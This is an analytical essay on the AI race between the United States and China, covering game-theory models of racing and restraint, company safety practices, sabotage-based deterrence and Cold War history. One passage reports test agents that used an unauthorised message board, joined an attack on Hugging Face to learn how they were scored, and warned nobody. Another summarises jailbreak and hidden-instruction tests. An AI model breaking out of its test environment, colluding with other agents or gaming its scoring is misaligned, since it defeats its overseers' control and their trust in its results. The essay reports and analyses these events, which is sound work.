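Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead gives a country time for safety work is partly consistent with the Armstrong model. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses safety of 0.4 while the second team chooses 0.2, so the two finish almost level. The leader can do this because a narrow victory in the model is worth as much as a wide one, but real companies and governments have reasons to stay further ahead, such as revenue and military advantage.

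Fudenberg and Koh include one of those reasons by letting a firm's profits grow with its capability. If the danger is high enough, the leader in their model advances somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the danger is low, both firms may keep racing.

Companies have sometimes used a lead to work on safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude in 2023, after public models had narrowed the gap. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before its release. By April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had once taken months, and people familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly.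 OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. These few cases fit the idea that developers put less effort into safety when a rival is close, but models and testing methods also changed over those years.

A country can also be ahead when none of its companies has a clear lead over the others. In September 2026 the best American models were nine points ahead of the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, but Anthropic and OpenAI were tied. Neither could have used that lead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind the other. An American lead over China would give more time for safety work only if the American companies slowed down together or their government made them.

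### Rivals as a reason to drop safeguards

Several developers have openly tied their safeguards to what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

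Geopolitics features more in other decisions. In February 2025, when Google abandoned its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, two of its executives wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should win it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. California had recently passed one requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Trump's order said American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries.

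A company or government that cites a rival may have another motive. The company may want to drop an expensive safeguard, and the government may dislike regulation for other reasons. Still, OpenAI's clause describes almost exactly the behaviour in the models, where one side cutting precautions leads the other to do the same.

The reverse also happens, as when OpenAI decided to publish its training-loss figures. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. That month, six companies signed an accord committing them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve them of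 the pressure to cut corners.

### Safety testing in China and the United States

The starkest published comparison is still CAISI's jailbreaking test from September 2025. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model that CAISI tested, complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. In another test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow them.

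The test covered only one Chinese company, and the models tested are now well over a year old. Anyone can download R1-0528 and retrain it to remove its refusals, so better refusals would offer limited protection against a determined attacker. The same is true of American models that companies release for download.

Safety practices divide less clearly by country in a broader comparison. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received the best mark, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI received Ds, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, failed. The institute noted that its grades reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where companies rely more on state regulation.

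China requires companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and assess them before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should check that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern political content, discrimination or privacy, whereas the leading American companies' voluntary tests concentrate on help with weapons, hacking and loss of control. Some Chinese institutions test for those dangers too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of Chinese and American models that covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking and deception.

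The poor grades of the Chinese companies and of Meta, which was behind the American leaders at the time, fit the prediction that capable companies put less effort into safety when they are behind. xAI's low grade does not fit, because its model Grok 4, released that same month, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. Seven companies are too few to separate the effect of being behind from differences in money, law and company culture.

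## When restraint serves each state's own interest

A competitor that fears losing takes fewer precautions, but a state that fears catastrophe enough may want to stop racing if its rival stops too. If the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the other would hold back, whereas in a trust dilemma that assurance would be enough for each to hold back.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

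Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma. They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. A leader that escapes attack may lose control of the superintelligence it builds. If it keeps control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning the race.

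Pursuing dominance through AI probably also raises the risk of losing control of it. To dominate, a superintelligence would have to beat every other advanced AI system as well as every army. Since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, a decisive advantage most likely requires a sudden leap, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Sudden leaps are also the hardest to make safe, because methods that controlled earlier systems may fail on a much stronger one, and developers would have little time to find replacements.

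This reasoning only affects people who accept both assumptions. An official who wants the world to run on American technology and expects no decisive advantage can dismiss it. So can someone who expects a sudden leap but thinks developers will solve the control problem in time.

A government may also accept the danger and still doubt its rival's good faith. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks nobody could enforce a treaty: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. Pethokoukis's warning applies to the United States stopping alone, which Katzke and Futerman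 do not propose. Ash's objection is harder for them to answer, because their case needs at least some trust.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The same post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a way to tell which game the states are in. If neither builds superintelligence, each gets 0. A state that builds it alone causes a catastrophe, worth −*k*, with probability *p* and otherwise wins, which is worth 1. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *p*) − *pk*, which is below 0 if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

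When both states build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If catastrophe costs 9 and losing safely costs 0.5, there are three possibilities:

| Chance of catastrophe | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 2.7% | Both states prefer a joint race to joint restraint |
| 2.7% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10% | Trust dilemma |

Game theorists call the first case Deadlock. Debates about the two dilemmas tend to leave it out, but it describes the view of anyone who thinks the danger of AI is tiny and the benefits are large. In that case, neither government has reason to want a treaty.

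The cost of losing does not affect the 10 per cent threshold, because that threshold compares building alone with joint restraint, and the rival wins in neither case. The post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a government needs. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and losing costs 0.5, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 38 per cent likely to do the same. If losing costs 4, that minimum rises to 67 per cent.

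An agreement also needs far more trust when the danger is only just above the threshold. At 11 per cent, with the harm from losing back at 0.5, the required trust is 87 per cent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If the true chance is near the lower end of that range, and the other numbers are right, an agreement could hold only between governments that were almost certain they could trust each other.

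The argument so far assumes each state has a single set of preferences. One reader of the post replied that leaders have their own, and that some may hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. A leader with that hope would value winning more and accept more risk.

Two RAND studies suggest that the dangers of advanced AI could give states reason to cooperate. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that choose between normal development and a faster, riskier kind. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of going fast outweigh the benefit of being first, although the countries may still race. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation,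 and finds that they could also create conditions for cooperation.

### A leader, a laggard and a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine what it should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a victory, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
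- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe victory is worth 1, so *C* = 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on capability and speed and more on luck.

If the winner was racing, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but if it had paused, there is no danger. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

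Take two equal rivals with *W* = 1, and suppose that a state racing alone is certain to finish first. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A lone racer gets 1 with probability 0.85 and −*C* with probability 0.15. Racing is therefore better than a joint pause only if

0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5, or *C* < 2.33.

The general formula in the paper's appendix agrees. A state should answer a pause with a pause if

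*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1,

where *s* is the racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe, *Q* is the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ. As σ approaches 0, the term e^(−*B*) vanishes. With *s* = 0.85 and *Q* = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.5/0.15 − 1, which is 2.33.

The threshold depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead, a state would race alone unless *C* were at least 9.

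Roussel and colleagues mostly set σ at 0.1, so that a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time. The threshold for equal rivals then falls to about 1.6. Above a second threshold, about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. Between the two thresholds, racing and pausing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. The table applies the appendix's formulas to equal rivals and to a contest in which one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 in speed that a state gains by racing. The names in brackets are the paper's.

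| *C* | Equal rivals | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 3 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

In the Subversion case, the leader is confident enough to be careful. The laggard can exploit this by racing alone, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. It will hold back only if *C* is above about 3.6.

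A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal rivals drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that pauses has a better chance of winning anyway.

### What the states would be agreeing to

Roussel and colleagues call their pause a moratorium, but in their formulas one of the two states still wins after both have paused, so the pause is closer to careful development by both sides. This difference matters to anyone who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded government does. In the Roussel model, that government has *W* = 1 and *C* = 0, so it always races against an equal rival. Katzke and Futerman use restraint to mean that nobody builds superintelligence, which protects each state from both defeat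 and catastrophe.

The two kinds of agreement also appeal to different states. A pause that preserves the leader's advantage suits the leader, but the laggard would need persuading. The opposite is true of cancelling the race. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to call it off. By this reasoning, China's progress gives the United States more reason to seek a truce. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory that the two countries would run together.

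Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that a state already in front should race harder in a contest with "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the last. AI could be such a contest if it speeds up its own development. They reply that evenly matched rivals gain least from extra effort, because each can match what the other does. That reply was more persuasive just after DeepSeek's breakthrough than it is in late 2026, when American officials can point to a lead of up to nine months.

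### When both sides can change speed

In the models so far, each state chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. They suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. It then has hazard λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

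Suppose that the two firms start level, exactly at the limit of what safety research can handle, and that the hazard beyond it is constant. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, there is no danger and profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). Each unit of initial profit is then worth

1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow at the full rate, α − β, but may end at any moment, which works like extra discounting. The value becomes

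1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get by racing together, so they should pace if the hazard is at least that large. For example, let α be 20 per cent a year, β 10 per cent, *r* 15 per cent and *g* one half. Profits grow by 5 per cent a year under pacing and 10 per cent under racing, so the threshold is a hazard of 5 per cent a year. If the hazard is 8 per cent, pacing is worth 10 and racing about 7.7. If it is 3 per cent, racing is worth 12.5, which is more than pacing.

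Even when pacing is better for both firms, racing can be stable. If a firm slows down while its rival keeps going, it loses the growth from its own progress, (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress harms it as much as before. A firm therefore gains by slowing down alone only if the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 10 per cent in the example. When the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, each firm does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or paces. Above 10 per cent, a race in which neither firm ever slows down is no longer stable.

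Trust appears to matter even more when the model is applied to great powers. A rival's progress probably hurts a state more than it hurts a company, so β may be close to α. If β were 19 per cent in the example, pacing would be worthwhile for both states at any hazard above 0.5 per cent a year, but racing would still be stable up to 10 per cent. Intense rivalry leaves the two states with almost no gain from a joint race, but it doesn't make it easier for either to quit unilaterally.

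Faster safety research lowers both limits. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with β back at 10 per cent, they fall to 2 and 4 per cent, because the firms can go faster without leaving the safe range and pacing therefore slows growth only a little. By contrast, Stafford and his co-authors found that safety research may encourage states to deploy a dangerous technology sooner.

Firms can sustain pacing if each keeps to the safe speed and threatens to race from then on if the other breaks away. The threat is weaker when progress is hidden. A firm that races in secret for a time *L* can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival can never recover if both then race at full speed. In the example, with a hazard of 6 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing survives only if each firm learns of the other's progress within about two years. At 5.2 per cent, the limit is about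 five months. Where restraint has only a small advantage over racing, even a few months of secret work could end it.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A government that also counted its citizens' deaths would find pacing worthwhile at a lower hazard.

### Racing despite the danger

Roussel and colleagues expect states to hold back once they fear catastrophe enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that fear may make no difference. Suppose that human-level AI is worth *V* to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each state suffers a loss *D*. The payoffs are:

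- for the state that deploys first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for the other state, −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Going first is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which a state deploys despite an expected loss.

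For instance, let π be 0.85, *V* 20, *I* 10 and *D* 100. Going first is worth 17 − 15 − 10, or −8, while going second is worth −15. If *D* rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −143 and −150, so going first is still better by 7. Tan argues that a nuclear standoff is different because a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious.

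If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than either result. Tan leaves this option out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. The Roussel model gives the same answer in that situation. If a lone racer is certain to finish first, a state facing an equal rival that races gets 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing and −0.15*C* by pausing, so *C* cancels there too. The two papers differ mainly in whether they assume the rival has already decided to race. Public evidence does not show that Beijing has decided to race for superintelligence.

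Small differences in trust can make Tan's result worse. If each state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80, going first seems to prevent a more dangerous deployment by the rival. With *D* at 100, the smallest prize that justifies going first falls from 11.8 to 5.9. It falls further as *D* grows, so the people most afraid of catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman.

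Tan proposes changing the payoffs through financial penalties for unsafe deployment and a promise to share the prize. In the first example, giving the loser 37.5 per cent of the prize would make each state wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. To have the same effect, a penalty would have to be twice one state's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but smaller penalties would still help.

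The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives a little evidence on how people respond to such incentives. Two careful players earned more over the whole game than two careless ones once the maximum risk exceeded about 13 per cent, so joint care was better at 60 and 90 per cent. Yet the players responded more to each other than to the risk. This fits the idea that restraint depends on reassurance, although each player in the game endangered only themselves.

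### Whether fear of losing control is growing

Roussel and colleagues believe that states are moving towards a stable pause because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Much of their evidence comes from American opinion polls. In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with it.

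*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites two newer polls. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Their questions differed, so the polls do not measure a trend, but both show widespread unease.

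Governments have moved both toward and away from restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month, and the new government safety institutes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the American institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety".

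Recent evidence of the danger comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, in computers that were supposed to have no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a person. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that draws on METR's work, found at least 20 agents that considered in their written reasoning whether to take part in the attack or other cheating, and three that considered alerting someone.

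The incident is stronger evidence about the chance of losing control than about the harm that would follow. The agents worked together against their developer's intentions, which should raise estimates of how often precautions fail. But they were seeking information about a test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether losing control of a stronger system would be disastrous. The incident should also make American officials less sure that their own companies are the safe ones, which would weaken the motive for racing that Tan describes.

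OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Tan predicts that such warnings will not slow a race unless they lead to new penalties or to sharing the prize. The attack helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development, but the companies' September accord put no limit on speed. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the suit succeeds, it would impose roughly the kind of penalty Tan has in mind, though only on one company in one country.

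Concern has spread inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI. There is much less evidence about China, whose perception of the danger matters just as much in these models. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but the polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are all American. A trust dilemma requires each government to believe that the other is afraid, and Washington can't learn from American polls whether the Chinese government is.

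## Sabotage, preventive attack and war

A government that doubts its rival's restraint can race or try to stop the rival's project by force. It has the most reason to use force if it expects to lose permanently.

### Why a losing state might strike first

A preventive attack targets a rival that is growing stronger, even if the rival has no plans to attack. It can look sensible to a government even if it expects a terrible war, as long as it expects peace to end worse. The rival could try to avert the attack by promising to use its future power with restraint. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such promises are hard to believe. Once the rival has the power, nothing will force it to keep its word, and the government knows this in advance.

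Suppose that a strike would lower the chance of domination by *r* but bring a chance *w* of major war. If domination is a loss of *D* and major war a loss of *W*, striking pays when

*r* × *D* > *w* × *W*.

In a hypothetical case, Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance that an American project will end in American domination, and believes that a strike would halve it. The strike carries a 10 per cent chance of a war twice as bad as domination. If *D* is the loss from domination, striking removes an expected loss of 0.3*D* and adds one of 0.2*D*, so it leaves Beijing better off on average. If the strike would lower the chance of domination only to 50 per cent, it would leave Beijing worse off. A government that puts the chance of domination at 5 per cent has little reason to consider a strike.

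Nuclear deterrence normally makes this question unnecessary, but AI might allow the leading country to undermine it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends using sabotage as a deterrent, concedes that this is "a high bar". But a rival that merely doubts its weapons would survive could respond by letting local commanders launch them, or by preparing to launch at the first warning of an attack. Both steps protect the deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A government that expects its deterrent to weaken also has a reason to force a confrontation while the deterrent still works.

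### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to promote stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The three expect a great power to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner lasting dominance. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from seeking such dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

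The proposal is partly a forecast that states will behave this way whatever anyone recommends, and partly advice. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast as cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even physical strikes on the compute and energy supplies that frontier training needs. On the advice side, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a deterrent. For that to work, each state must be able to observe and damage its rival's project. Both also need a shared understanding of what would trigger an attack, and some way to keep the response limited.

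Large data centres are hard to hide, but a new training method may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. False alarms are as dangerous as missed projects. If one project in twenty were a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service flagged 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects, only about a third of its alarms would be real.

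Destroying a country's data centres may delay it only briefly if its compute is growing fast and its chip factories survive. Suppose its compute triples every year, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the factories alone. After *t* years the country has 3^*t* − 0.9 times its original compute. It regains its original compute in seven months, when 3^*t* = 1.9. It reaches ten times that amount only about a month later than it would have without the attack, because most of the chips it needs for that had not been made when the attack came. Replacing buildings and power supplies might take longer than replacing chips, but the government could give its leading project every other company's surviving chips, and the researchers would still have their knowledge.

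The threat of a short delay can still deter racing. The American lead is three to nine months, so a seven-month setback could erase it, and a company or government that races to be first would have wasted its effort. But the follower would then be ahead, and the former leader would have the same reason to attack it.

**Agreeing on a trigger.** The obvious trigger for sabotage or attack is the point at which AI takes over the work of improving itself, but evidence from Anthropic suggests that this happens gradually. Beijing could read the company's announcement that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress as a warning or as marketing for a share sale. Nuclear deterrence survived some vagueness about what would provoke a response, but a nuclear launch, unlike this gradual change, is a single event that both sides would recognise.

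**Keeping the response limited.** A saboteur could begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and leave physical strikes until last. For the response to stay limited, the victim would have to understand that the attacker meant to go no further. That would be hard for a government whose power stations have just failed or whose territory a nuclear-armed rival has just bombed.

These difficulties help explain why Wildeford titled an essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also questioned the legitimacy of threatening sabotage, which they called "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the unilateral and coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance. Their reply is persuasive if the target really is seeking dominance, but less so if the target is a private company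 that says it is building a product. A government that is attacked by mistake will also not care about the attacker's reasons.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones to AI's strategic importance. Deterrence needs a rival that believes in the danger and is ready to act on it. But China's published plans focus on adopting AI, and there is no public evidence that Beijing is preparing to attack American data centres. MAIM may therefore describe a future crisis better than the present.

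### Sabotage by agreement

The AI Futures Project has proposed a deal under which the United States and China would stop AI from rapidly improving itself but keep building data centres. Both governments would accept in advance that, if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. The proposal is part of Plan A, which the group released in July 2026 and which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

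Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described two ways of doing this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. New chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or each country could put its new data centres where the rival could seize them without invading its homeland. American ones might go in Mongolia, and Chinese ones in Canada. He calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". It would make the damage easier to inflict than under MAIM, and less likely to start a war.

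The new compute would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, so the plan depends on someone actually destroying the chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, runaway self-improvement would therefore be about 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as it would have been without the deal, and in 2040 roughly 600 times as fast.

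A threat to destroy a rival's data centres may be hard to believe, as Kokotajlo's interviewer pointed out, drawing on an objection by Tom Davidson. A country that carries it out must expect to lose its own data centres. If that loss is *K*, and the loss from being dominated is *D*, the country should attack only when the chance of domination exceeds *K*/*D*. Early in the deal, *K* might be a tenth of *D*, so any chance above 10% would justify an attack. Ten years later, with most of the economy running on AI, *K* might be half of *D*, and a rival could get away with a project that had up to a 50% chance of leading to domination.

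Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. He accepts that other countries might be "too chicken" to act if an American company claimed, with some evidence, that it could now build superintelligence safely. He argues that they would then have judged the risk to be fairly low, and that the world would at least have had several more years to prepare. This is a fair argument for choosing Plan A over an uncontrolled race, but a weaker defence of the threat itself, which would fail if the danger was real but uncertain.

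In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first. Nuclear submarines are stabilising because they can survive an attack and retaliate. A data centre in Mongolia would not survive, so during a false alarm its owner might feel pressure to use it before it is destroyed.

### What past arms races show

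Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, wrote the classic model of an arms race between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, one side's level changes at the rate

*ky* − *ax* + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its own weapons slows its buildup, and *g* is its grievance, which makes it arm even against an unarmed rival. Two identical states each settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*) units of arms if *a* is larger than *k*, and otherwise arm without limit. With *a* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.3, each side settles at 10 units if *g* is 2 and 20 units if *g* is 4.

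The model also shows why the link between arms races and war is hard to measure. Grievances lead states to build up arms, and they can also cause war directly. Heavily armed rivals would then fight more often than others even if the weapons had no effect on the risk of war.

Early studies disagreed widely about whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars as many separate disputes, one for each pair of countries. Paul Diehl (1983) recounted with different measures and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

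Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) pointed out in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* that studies that begin with disputes leave out any arms race that prevented one. If 90 of 100 arms races led to no dispute and 8 of the other 10 ended in war, such a study would find a war rate of 80 per cent when the true rate was 8 per cent. They therefore looked for arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They counted an arms race when both sides increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the idea that arming usually keeps the peace.

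Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes some of the effect of hostility, but not all of it, because some rivals are more hostile than others. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found that arms races were most likely where the stakes and the uncertainty were high, as in disputes over territory or soon after a new leader took office. Those conditions could also lead to war without an arms race. Nioutsikos writes that the debate has apparently reached a stalemate.

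The evidence also applies only loosely to AI. Miller (2025) observes that a modern arms race would not consist of simple spending, manpower or ships. Private companies pay for most AI development, and they would probably do so even without a foreign rival. Susan Sample's work from the late 1990s may matter more. She found that the link between arms build-ups and war was strong before 1945 and disappeared afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a likely reason, so an AI that seemed to threaten a country's ability to retaliate with them could remove the protection that rivals have had since 1945.

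### The strike on China that Washington rejected

American leaders once debated a preventive attack on a Chinese nuclear programme that they thought would change the balance of power. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the debate from declassified documents. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Another official remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could take out the facilities.

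In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons facilities. They preferred to act with Moscow and saw "no guarantee" that force would work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rebuffed American approaches. That September Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, discussed with the head of Taiwan's intelligence service how to delay the Chinese programme, and officials began to consider a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

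The most important opposition came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He argued that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries, a phrase quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson also doubted that a strike would work. The United States could not be sure of destroying everything, and China could rebuild, according to a summary of his argument in Burr and Richelson's document collection, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

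On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, though they remained open to joint action with Moscow. The Soviet government was still not interested, and Johnson was running for election. China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium but learned afterwards that it contained enriched uranium, so a strike aimed mainly at plutonium production could have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

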